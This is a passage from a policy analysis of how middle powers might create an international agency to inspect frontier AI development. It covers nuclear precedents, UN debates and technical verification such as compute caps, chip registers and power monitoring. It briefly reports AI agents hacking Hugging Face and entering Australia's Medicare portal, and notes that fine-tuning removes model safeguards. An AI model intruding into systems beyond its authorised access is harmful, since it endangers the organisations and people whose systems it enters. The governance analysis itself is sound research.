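| Pakistan | Global standards and legal guardrails | Hedged |
| Indonesia | Risk thresholds (Seoul); a central role for the UN (BRICS) | Unclear |
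| Mexico | Risk thresholds (Seoul) | Unclear |
| Nigeria | Risk thresholds (Seoul) | Unclear |

### What the nuclear order taught India and Brazil

The NPT recognises as nuclear powers only the five states that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967. An AI treaty could divide countries in the same way if it capped the computing power anyone may use for training. American and Chinese companies would keep the models they already have, and a country that started late could never catch up.

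India refused to sign the NPT because it considered this division discriminatory. After it tested a device in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten controls on their sales. The restrictions extended well beyond nuclear plants, including to computers. In the late 1980s the United States refused to sell India one of its most powerful Cray supercomputers, which could have helped to design weapons, and sold it a weaker one for weather forecasting. India set up a state centre in 1988 to build its own supercomputers. Indians who fear that controls on dangerous AI will turn into controls on development therefore have a precedent in computing.

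Brazil's dispute is narrower, because it joined the NPT in 1998 and accepts IAEA inspections but has refused the Additional Protocol. Brazilian governments have argued that the country already does its share while the nuclear powers have not disarmed. They also want to protect their uranium enrichment technology, and in 2004 they disagreed with the IAEA over how much of the centrifuges at the Resende plant its inspectors could see. An AI company would have the same worry about showing its methods to foreign inspectors.

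Brazil and India have nevertheless accepted inspection on terms they found fair. Since the early 1990s, Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency that works alongside the IAEA. In 2008, India agreed to put civil reactors of its choosing under safeguards, and in exchange supplier countries reopened nuclear trade with it. India kept its weapons programme closed to inspectors. Pakistan, which is also outside the NPT, got no such exemption from the suppliers' trade restrictions, so it has reason to think the terms depend on a country's political ties.

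India's and Brazil's nuclear histories do not settle what either government thinks about AI. In the parts of his speech that IANS reported, Jaishankar did not connect AI to the NPT, and Brazil's 2023 warning about the Security Council concerned the choice of forum. Distrust of nuclear inspectors is also not common to the whole group, since Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria all have the Additional Protocol in force.

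The complaint that inspection falls on the weak would be less convincing if an AI agency examined only the most capable models. Those models come mainly from companies in the United States and China, so inspectors would spend their time there and have nothing to visit in most developing countries. Governments that resent the concentration of power could gain from an agency that lets them see inside the companies that hold it.

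How well that reply works depends on what the inspectors check. If they track chips, as Belfield and Brundage suggest, they will need to enter data centres wherever companies build them, including in Malaysia. Malaysia would then have to admit inspectors because of models that a foreign company trains and controls, adding to the burdens its foreign minister listed.

### Access that another government can withdraw

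The fear of exclusion became much more concrete in June 2026. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the US government lifted the controls. A foreign hospital or ministry that relied on either model would have lost access because of a decision its own government had no say in.

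The United States may also ask countries to choose between partners. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains. The draft would bar members from taking part in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which started in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Reuters, which first reported the undated letter, could not establish whether the department would send it.

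The wording is broad enough to cover bodies with no connection to China. If Washington applied it to an international AI agency, a government might have to weigh membership against its supply of chips. Countries have so far avoided that choice. Kazakhstan, for example, joined the Chinese organisation, signed up to Pax Silica and endorsed the September call.

These episodes can support opposite conclusions about an agency. One is that a country should depend on foreigners as little as possible and avoid giving any outside body a say over its AI. The other is that one foreign government already has control, and shared rules would at least give other countries a vote. India's speeches lean towards the first view, and Belize's prime minister came closer to the second.

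### Who pays for restrictions on open-weight models?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can reduce this dependence but not end it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes the fullest case that restricting these models would hurt poorer countries. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, which includes the capital, and does not speak for the national government.

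He starts from the shortage of hardware, citing a 2024 study that found that only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions and only 30 of those have the specialised chips AI needs. The United States and China together had 49 cloud regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52. Most countries therefore cannot train a leading model, but they can download a smaller one, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to their own language and laws. Otherwise they must send their data to a foreign company and hope that it keeps serving them.

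Gomes expects that restrictions would push people towards unofficial channels and unsupervised foreign suppliers. As indirect evidence, he points to a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and to employees who use AI tools their companies prohibit. Both cases show that people get round controls, but neither involves a ban on publishing model weights or shows that the controls left the world less safe than it would have been without them.

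The cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Gomes argues that this won't necessarily close the gap, because it makes models cheaper to use but not to train. A country could have very cheap AI and still depend on the company that supplies it.

The argument for restriction is that nobody can recall a published model. Gomes accepts that users can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. Britain's AI Security Institute found that this took only a few dozen examples and a few minutes. He notes that researchers have done the same to closed models whose owners let customers fine-tune them. But the owner of a closed model can stop offering fine-tuning once it notices the abuse, while the publisher of an open model has no way to intervene.

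Countries without their own models are also the least able to withstand an accident. In 2022 a ransomware gang without anything like today's AI crippled Costa Rica's finance ministry and other public bodies so badly that the president declared a national emergency. If a developer published a model with the hacking skill of Claude Mythos, attackers everywhere would get it the same day, and the countries with the fewest security engineers would probably be the last to repair their systems.

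That is a strong reason to test the most capable models before anyone publishes them, but a weak reason to restrict small models that run on an office server. It also does not justify how Anthropic and the US government handled Mythos, when most governments got no early access to prepare. A fair rule would delay publishing a dangerous model and use the delay to help defenders in poorer countries as well as rich ones. The September signatories asked for testing before release but did not mention open models, so they left this problem to whoever drafts the details.

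Gomes defends open models on grounds of sovereignty but still wants an international body that works somewhat like the IAEA. He would let models circulate and put the safeguards into the chips, which would attest to what they were running. His proposal also raises a sovereignty problem, because every country would have to trust a checking device inside machines designed by foreign companies.

### Kenya and South Africa

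William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa signed the September call, although their countries have as much reason to fear exclusion as Nigeria does. African leaders had expressed that fear strongly in the Security Council a year earlier, when Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism".

The call doesn't give either president's reasons for signing, but both countries have relevant experience. Kenya belongs to the international network of AI institutes, where governments compare testing methods. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, joined the NPT in 1991 and let the IAEA check that they were gone. Inspection helped it return to international trade and diplomacy. This history shows that inspection can be a good experience for a country of the Global South, though any link to Ramaphosa's signature would be a guess.

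The wording on fair access probably made the call easier for both to sign. But the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland promises oversight "without widening the gap between countries", which only limits how oversight should work and doesn't entitle any country to models, chips or grants.

The leaders' firmer request, for expertise and trusted evaluation in every region, would help Kenya judge models built elsewhere but not build its own. Jaishankar says every nation has a right to build its own, and this difference may partly explain the distance between India and the signatories. A more generous clause might have drawn in more countries, but it would have required money and chips that few of the signatories control.

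### Is anyone offering benefits in return for verification?

Besides inspecting its members, the IAEA trains staff and supports projects in cancer treatment, farming and water management. Since 2019 it has also held a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan that members can buy from if their normal supplies fail. The buyer must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and no unresolved problems under it. A country that accepts inspection therefore gets some protection against losing its fuel supply, and many governments now want the same kind of protection for their access to AI.

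A similar arrangement for AI could use the shared regional pools of chips that participants proposed at the Bridgetown summit in November 2026. A country would get guaranteed computing time if it let outsiders check the large data centres on its territory. Malaysia or Saudi Arabia would have something to offer even without a frontier model, because companies want to build data centres there.

The published accounts of the Bridgetown summit don't report anyone linking access to AI with inspections. Telecompaper reported that Finland's transport and communications ministry concluded from the summit that countries should pay more attention to sharing the benefits evenly. Xinhua paraphrased the host, Mia Mottley, as saying that every country should be able to build, test and use AI "on its own terms". Requiring inspections as a condition of access could conflict with that position.

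Guterres presented AI as a political issue as much as a technical one, saying in Bridgetown that it was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", according to allAfrica. His proposed framework would improve oversight of that power but did not promise poorer countries a share of it. According to the version on Government.nl, the Paris signatories declared a common interest in AI that is "widely available to all", but they did not say who would pay for it.

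The closest thing to a working exchange of scarce technology for checks is between individual countries. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to the equivalent of 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. But the United States set the terms and receives the reports, and the checks protect American technology from diversion but give other countries no information about whether American models are safe.

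China's cooperation organisation may offer developing countries a better deal on access, and Chinese companies already supply strong open-weight models at very little cost. A government that can get AI this way has less reason to accept inspection in return for it. An agency would have to offer something that countries cannot get more easily elsewhere, such as a supply of advanced chips that no single government can stop. The NPT's record suggests that these countries would also want the leading states to accept obligations with deadlines, since the non-nuclear states are still waiting for the disarmament they were promised.

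## Whether an agency could work without the United States and China

Any such obligations would fall mainly on the United States and China. Both addressed the Security Council on 23 September 2026, two days after the launch of the Nordic call, and press accounts of their speeches record no offer to admit inspectors. Middle powers can therefore set up an agency without them or look for a way to persuade them to join.

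### The Security Council meets on frontier AI

France held the Council's presidency that month and used it to call a ministerial meeting, which its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that the Council should deal with AI because AI spreads expertise useful for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that Barrot compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said "the international community must now regulate AI".

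A day earlier, President Macron had told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power, models and "the capacity to audit these models", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). France counts as hedging because, in the reported parts of their speeches, the two men asked for international rules and more auditors but not for an international body to do the auditing.

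Bengio and three company heads briefed the ministers. The table lists their main proposals, as Xinhua reported them in *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). One speaker mentioned agent traces, which are records of the steps an AI agent took.

| Speaker | Proposals | Place on the scale of powers |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel | A common definition of AI incidents, shared reporting, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | Incident reporting |
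| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring abilities and risks, rapid incident reports, and secure channels for sharing threats | Standards and incident reporting |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common tests, incident notices, and systems that let states assess models and verify commitments | Verification |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Mandatory sharing of full agent traces, and more use of open-source AI | Incident reporting, made compulsory |

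Amodei asked for more than almost any government had in the three earlier debates. A ban on AI-made biological weapons would give inspectors a rule to check, and he wanted states to be able to check it. Xinhua's account leaves open which states could take part and whether a company could refuse them. Letting all 193 UN members study a model's hacking ability might help some of them attack others, but limiting access to a few would leave the rest dependent on those few, as most were with Claude Mythos.

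Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that people can monitor it and keep it safe. Someone would have to judge that evidence. He accepted that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), but he did not ask for inspectors.

Executives risk little by requesting international control that their own government has already ruled out. The requests may still be sincere, because a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, and a rule that applied to every company would prevent that. Anthropic and OpenAI could show that they are sincere by inviting inspectors from the countries that signed the September call, much as the United States volunteered civil nuclear plants for IAEA inspection.

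OpenAI's agents had hacked Delangue's company in July. He wanted more disclosure but was wary of restricting models, partly because his engineers had defended themselves with a Chinese one. They used it because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). An agency that set safety rules for models would have to make sure defenders could still use them.

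### How Washington and Beijing answered

Michael Kratsios of the White House told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said worries about control were no reason to pause development or to constrain it with a new global structure. He advised governments to build their own expertise and institutions and to share best practices, which is close to what Britain already does. He had taken the same position a year earlier, in a speech that the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* welcomed as firm notice that the UN would not dictate American policy.

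The US government accepts some state control of AI companies but objects to other countries having a say in it. In June 2026 it used export controls to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, a stronger power than any the September signatories proposed for their institution. A later administration might think differently, since Antony Blinken spoke in the same chamber in 2024 of eventually enforcing international norms. But an agency that started work now would have to operate without American consent.

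China's ambassador, Fu Cong, sounded more welcoming. He called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Weeks earlier, he had said that China would work with other countries through the UN on major AI governance questions (China Daily, 2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) said China did not oppose international oversight within a UN framework.

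Fu also insisted that countries should be free to choose their AI technology, and warned against forming a "petty us-vs.-them clique" that makes others take sides. Most signatories of the September call are American allies, so the Chinese government could easily see an agency they founded alone as such a clique.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China founded in July 2026, is better evidence of whether foreign inspectors could enter Chinese laboratories than support for oversight in principle. Magliveras (2026) reviews its founding agreement, under which WAICO will match countries that need AI with countries that supply it, help train people, coordinate standards and governance rules, encourage open-source AI, and support the UN's work. WAICO covers only civilian uses, and its functions do not include inspections or checking that members keep the rules.

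A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an academic blog about international law, cited the IAEA as a precedent and proposed a WAICO with authority to monitor compliance and harmonise safety standards. Under the signed agreement, WAICO's council can set up subsidiary bodies. If members cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide, so China has no formal veto. But a new subsidiary body would not oblige any member to open its laboratories to inspection.

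WAICO's membership is growing quickly. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members, eight of which joined after the signing ceremony. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa are members and also signed the September call. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading international institution for AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Two months later he asked the UN to explore creating another international AI institution. These three governments could raise verification in both WAICO and the UN, which would make it harder for China to dismiss the idea as Western.

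### A warning channel for two

The United States and China also deal with each other directly. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, they agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI. Economic officials had discussed early warnings in New York beforehand, according to Hürriyet Daily News (*US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's one-page statement gave few details, according to Wu (2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

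On 10 November, shortly before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

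On the scale used here, the channel between the United States and China is incident reporting. Each government decides what to tell the other, and neither can check for omissions. Other countries get no warning from it. Such a channel would not have helped Australia when an OpenAI agent entered its Medicare statistics portal.

Such a channel could eventually lead to inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and agreed to inspect each other's missile sites 24 years later, in a 1987 treaty. AI is developing too fast for inspections to take that long to arrange.

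*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict dangerous research and the scale of AI training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligence a possible cause of human extinction. Their plan relies on verification because the parties do not trust one another.

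If the United States and China agreed to inspections, inspectors could reach most of the important frontier AI laboratories, and middle powers would join a system that others had designed. But the September 2026 understanding contains no limits on either country. The Straits Times reported that Trump agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

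### Where an agency's inspectors could go

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot impose obligations on a state without its consent. If the 20 countries founded an agency, they could give its inspectors a right of entry only in their own territory. Most frontier developers have their main laboratories in the United States or China, where the inspectors would have no authority.

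The UN offers no easy way to bind the United States or China without their consent. Either country can veto a Security Council decision that would bind every member state. The General Assembly can adopt a treaty over their objections, but it cannot make them join.

A company could invite the agency's inspectors in. An American company might need its government's permission to do so, even if the United States took no part in the agency, because US export controls can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export.

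An agency without the United States and China would still have places to inspect, because companies must obey the law wherever they operate. If Britain joined, it could give inspectors access to Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory with its headquarters in London. American companies also rent and build data centres in many other countries.

The International Criminal Court already uses territory in this way. It can prosecute citizens of non-member countries for crimes committed on a member's territory. In 2025 the United States, which is not a member, sanctioned the court's prosecutor and several of its judges, citing the court's actions against Americans and Israelis. AI inspectors who entered an American company's premises abroad, and the government that let them in, might face similar treatment.

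### What middle powers can bargain with

The Netherlands has the best-known asset, ASML. In theory, ASML could sell new machines only to chipmakers whose AI customers accept inspection. That would affect both the United States and China, but slowly, since chipmakers would keep using the machines they have. The most important of those chipmakers, TSMC, is in Taiwan, which is not a UN member and relies on the United States for its defence.

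The Dutch have already used much of their leverage over China. Under American pressure, they have kept ASML's most advanced machines from Chinese buyers since 2019, so they cannot now threaten to withhold them. They could offer to sell the machines in return for inspections, but the United States would try to stop the sale. It has the means to do so because ASML makes the machines' light source, a vital part, in San Diego.

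China can retaliate too. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which left carmakers in several countries short of simple but essential chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. A condition on all advanced chipmaking would reach well beyond one company and would provoke both the United States and China.

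Countries that host data centres have more direct leverage. They can make operating permits conditional on admitting inspectors, who could then see the hardware and the operator's records. The United Arab Emirates, for example, signed the September call and is the site of a one-gigawatt data centre that OpenAI and its partners announced in 2025. But its chips need American export licences. Washington could refuse the next shipment, and companies could move their most sensitive work back to the United States, leaving the host country to inspect the less important machines.

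Access to a large market may be worth more than either, because it reaches developers wherever they are. The EU already uses it through its AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models on the European market to evaluate them and, since August 2026, fine companies that refuse. The September signatories did not request compelled access of this kind, and the EU did not need American or Chinese consent to introduce it. An agency could give countries outside the EU the same power if they passed similar laws and pooled their testers. Like the testing in the September call, this power would miss models that a developer only uses internally.

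Conditions on market access would invite trade retaliation. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Two months earlier, Canada had dropped its digital services tax after he broke off trade talks over it. The EU's market is much larger than Canada's, so it can resist for longer, though its companies also depend on American chips and cloud services.

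A country can gain access in a friendlier way by being good at testing models. Developers give Britain's institute access partly because its findings are useful to them, and few governments would punish a country for this skill. Even a new institute can gain some access. Anthropic has agreed to joint safety evaluations with Australia's AI Safety Institute, which the government announced only in December 2025, according to the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*. Both institutes keep their access only while the companies agree.

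A neutral country might be more acceptable to both the United States and China as an inspector. The Lowy Institute, a research group in Sydney, argues that a country without frontier laboratories has none of its own to favour. Such a country also has little use for a rival's secrets, whereas an inspector from a leading AI country might be spying. Neutrality would help only after the United States and China had decided that they wanted an agreement, because inspectors would still need their consent.

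Of these assets, market access looks the most useful for an agency that starts without the United States and China. It gives governments legal power over foreign companies, which they can use gradually, starting with a modest demand for test results. A threat to stop selling chipmaking machines is much harder to scale down, and probably too dangerous for the Netherlands to make alone.

### The nuclear test-ban treaty as a precedent

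Middle powers have rescued an arms control agreement from deadlock before. Diplomats negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva, at a conference where any state could block a decision. In August 1996 India blocked the draft, mainly because the nuclear powers would not promise to disarm by a fixed date. Australia then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

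The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force because it needs ratification by 44 named states and still lacks several. The United States and China signed it but did not ratify it, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but its preparatory commission in Vienna already runs more than 300 monitoring stations around the world. They pick up vibrations in the ground, sound in the sea and air, and radioactive traces in the atmosphere. The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. This is encouraging for an AI agency because it shows that governments can build and run the technical part of verification without waiting for every important state to ratify.

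Scientists began that work in 1976, when experts from many countries, on Sweden's initiative, started studying how to detect nuclear tests by sharing seismic data. By the time serious negotiations opened in 1994, diplomats had a fair idea of what a network could detect. Middle powers could likewise develop ways of checking AI before countries agree on rules.

The precedent is much less encouraging about overcoming opposition from the leading states. In 1996 Australia had to bypass the opposition of India, which was not then a declared nuclear power, while the United States and China both supported the text and signed it on the day it opened. On AI, the leading country objects most. Australia also brought the Assembly a finished draft after more than two years of negotiation, while the September signatories have no draft.

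The test ban was also easier to monitor from a distance. A large underground explosion shakes instruments thousands of kilometres away, so a station in Australia can detect a test in North Korea without North Korea's permission. A training run gives off no such signal, so inspectors would have to enter the data centre, or at least obtain its records, even to detect one.

Those sensors have limits even for nuclear tests. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably carrying out tests that broke the ban on all nuclear explosions, however small. Russia denied it. The treaty provides for on-site inspections to settle such disputes, but they cannot begin until it enters into force. The test ban is therefore a good argument for building a monitoring system early, but it does not show that inspectors could enter a country that has not agreed to admit them.

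#### An Australian verification programme

The Lowy Institute wants Australia to build on its experience with the nuclear test-ban treaty. Australia hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country, and has a government office that handles its nuclear and chemical obligations. That office has experience in verification but lacks expertise in AI. Australia's AI Safety Institute has that expertise, but it has no explicit verification mandate and its budget is $29.9 million over four years. The Lowy Institute proposes a research programme that the two bodies would plan together and that universities, start-ups and data-centre operators could join.

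Australia has 160 data centres and 90 more in development, where researchers could test verification methods such as recognising AI training from patterns of electricity use. Operators could volunteer their sites, and new buildings could include monitoring equipment from the start. This would be cheap compared with founding an agency, and it should provoke little retaliation because participation would be voluntary. The work would also be useful if the United States and China later made a bilateral deal and needed to verify it.

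The Lowy Institute concedes that Beijing is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral. A multinational team could reduce that problem. In the IAEA system, a state can object to particular inspectors and ask for others, and an AI agency could allow the same. Australians might then develop the equipment while people from countries on better terms with China, such as Singapore or Kazakhstan, join the visits to China. But a state can also delay a visit by abusing its right to reject inspectors.

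### Could Canada lead a coalition?

In June 2026, policy advisers and researchers met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the International AI Safety Report. Participants suggested that middle powers, possibly led by Canada, could create an authority over AI companies separate from the United States and China, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. One speaker, just back from California, said that staff at several leading AI companies wanted middle powers to step in because they did not trust the American government to act in good faith. The event's rules kept speakers anonymous, so this is weak evidence of what the companies' employees think.

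Another adviser said that if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada did not have "the right chips" to make such a demand. The adviser apparently meant bargaining chips, though Canada also lacks the computer chips that would give it leverage. The adviser saw this weakness as a reason to build a coalition. Canada does have respected researchers, including Bengio, and Carney had urged middle powers to work together in a speech at Davos that January.

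Carney has not committed to one approach. BetaKit noted reports that, at the Group of Seven summit that same week, he agreed that the United States could lead a coalition on AI. In September he signed the Nordic call. The two positions are compatible if he wants international cooperation regardless of who organises it, but an American-led coalition would be unlikely to send foreign inspectors into American laboratories.

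A coalition might be most useful for protecting its members from economic pressure. The United States could pressure Canada over its tax because Canada stood alone, and the Netherlands would be just as exposed if it alone attached conditions to chip machines. Since 2023 the EU has had a legal instrument for answering economic coercion against a member with joint trade measures. A wider group could promise a similar response if a leading power punished any member for admitting inspectors. The signatories of the September call made no such promise.

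## Whether frontier AI development can be inspected

Many officials and experts doubt that AI development offers inspectors anything to check, even if they can enter a data centre. In October 2026 Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, responded to calls for a comprehensive ban by describing verification as technically "practically impossible", according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). He pointed out that states may keep their most advanced work secret, and that AI has many users, has both civilian and military uses, and spreads quickly into other systems.

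These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could police all AI. They matter much less for a rule about the largest training runs, because few companies can afford one and each takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. A treaty could limit the amount of compute used to train a model, what developers do with that compute, or what the finished model can do. Inspectors can check the amount of compute fairly well, its use less well, and a model's abilities least well. But a model's abilities make it dangerous, and compute is only a rough guide to them.

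### A worked example: a cap of 10^26 operations

Suppose states agreed to cap the training of any model at 10^26 operations. In 2024, when no training run had exceeded that number, Belfield described it as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny. Developers have since exceeded it, so a new treaty might set a higher cap, but the same arithmetic would apply.

An advanced AI chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of that speed:

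- One chip does 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds, or about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day.
- Reaching 10^26 operations therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days.
- A site with 30,000 chips gets there in about 96 days.
- At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, the site draws about 42 megawatts.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure for Nvidia's H100 chip, about 1.6 kilowatts with cooling. It puts the average American household's use at 1.2 kilowatts, so even at 1.4 kilowatts per chip the site would use as much electricity as 35,000 homes.

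A site like that is hard to hide because its owner has to buy 30,000 chips from one of a few suppliers, cool them, and obtain a large power connection. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts by their cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 of these chips would need more than three years to reach the cap even at full speed, so inspectors could rule out a violation by that site alone by counting its chips, without seeing any code.

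#### What weakens the cap

A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer. About 4,000 chips could reach the cap in two years while drawing under 6 megawatts, less than satellites can reliably detect. Parshall estimates that two years is about the longest covert run worth starting under a strict treaty, because a run started later with better methods would overtake a longer one.

Developers can also spread training over many sites. In ordinary training, all the chips update a single copy of the model after every step, so they need to be close together. In distributed training, separate groups of chips each train their own copy and exchange updates only occasionally. Parshall's simulations suggest that this adds little to the total compute unless there are many groups with little memory and slow connections. Inspectors would then have to add up the compute used at sites that might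 belong to different companies or be in different countries.

More efficient training is a bigger problem, because it lets a developer build an equally capable model without breaking the rule. Parshall uses an estimate that training efficiency currently improves about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and the 30,000 chips would finish it in 11 days. States could keep lowering the cap, but that would bring in more developers and require inspectors to find smaller sites.

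Developers also use heavy computation after initial training, both to train models further on difficult tasks and to let finished models reason for longer before answering. Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, notes that longer reasoning can add capabilities without a new training run. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), he therefore treats training compute as a useful warning sign for now rather than a permanent measure of what a model can do. Counting all the computation spent on a model would partly solve this problem, but inspectors would then have to distinguish computation that improves the model from computation that serves customers.

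### Seven ways to check

The table compares the main methods. Its readiness judgements start from the estimates in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and take account of later experiments. Scher and Thiergart worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the draft treaty on superintelligence.

| Method | What it can detect | How intrusive it is | Readiness in December 2026 |
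|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Who owns how many chips, and where | Low | Feasible for new chips; many existing ones are untraced |
| Site visits | Whether declared chips are present and stay there | High | Ready, if the host agrees |
| Power monitoring | Hidden sites, and whether chips are training a model | Low from the grid, higher inside a data centre | Promising, but tested on single chips and simulations |
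| Workload records | What the chips did, if the records are true | Moderate for billing data, very high for code | Billing data exist; checks on their truth need more work |
| Checks built into hardware | A chip's location, connections or memory contents | Low in daily use, but both sides must trust the device | Mostly still in development |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost any violation that employees know about | Moderate | Ready |
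| Model evaluation | What a particular model can do | Moderate to high | In use, but results are incomplete |

### Counting chips and finding hidden sites

A register would give each advanced chip a unique number and record who owns it and where it is. Belfield also proposes random audits and a record of every transfer. Companies would have to reveal little, and the narrow supply chain makes a register practical for new chips. For example, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need.

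The chips already in use are harder to register. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number with no known owner between hundreds of thousands and millions, while a developer needs only 30,000 for the run in the example.

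Site visits are the simplest way to check a register. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. But visits are intrusive, and a count does not show what the chips are computing. A chip could instead prove its rough location remotely by answering signals from servers in known places, since replies from farther away take longer to arrive. The chip would need to hold a secret key that its owner cannot extract, and today's chips are not secure enough for that.

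Neither method finds undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and concluded that, as the compute needed for a violation fell, the search for hidden sites would be the first part of verification to fail. A small data centre looks like an ordinary building, so inspectors would have far more places to search.

Parshall is more optimistic because even small data centres use electricity in an unusual way. The smallest sites he examined have 16 H100 chips, the most the draft superintelligence treaty would leave unregistered. Such a site draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 homes. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use that much on average, but most use far less at night. In a sample of 796 larger buildings, only six had a nearly constant load.

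Utilities have done similar work to find stolen electricity. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year at about 4,000 sites, each drawing roughly as much power as 16 AI chips. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with what the meters there recorded, and so cut the theft by more than 80%.

An operator could still hide chips behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall calculates that, in many scenarios, finding such sites would take about as many physical inspections as the US workplace safety agency already carries out, some 30,000 a year. His estimate excludes sites that generate their own power off the grid. A more serious limitation for an international agency is that the data come from utilities, which a state can pressure or control. Grid monitoring is therefore better suited to a government looking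 for a dishonest company than to foreign inspectors looking for a secret government programme.

### What power use reveals about the work

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know whether the chips are training a model or doing something permitted. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no published study as of April 2026 had measured how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as AI training. Several experiments since then have begun to measure this.

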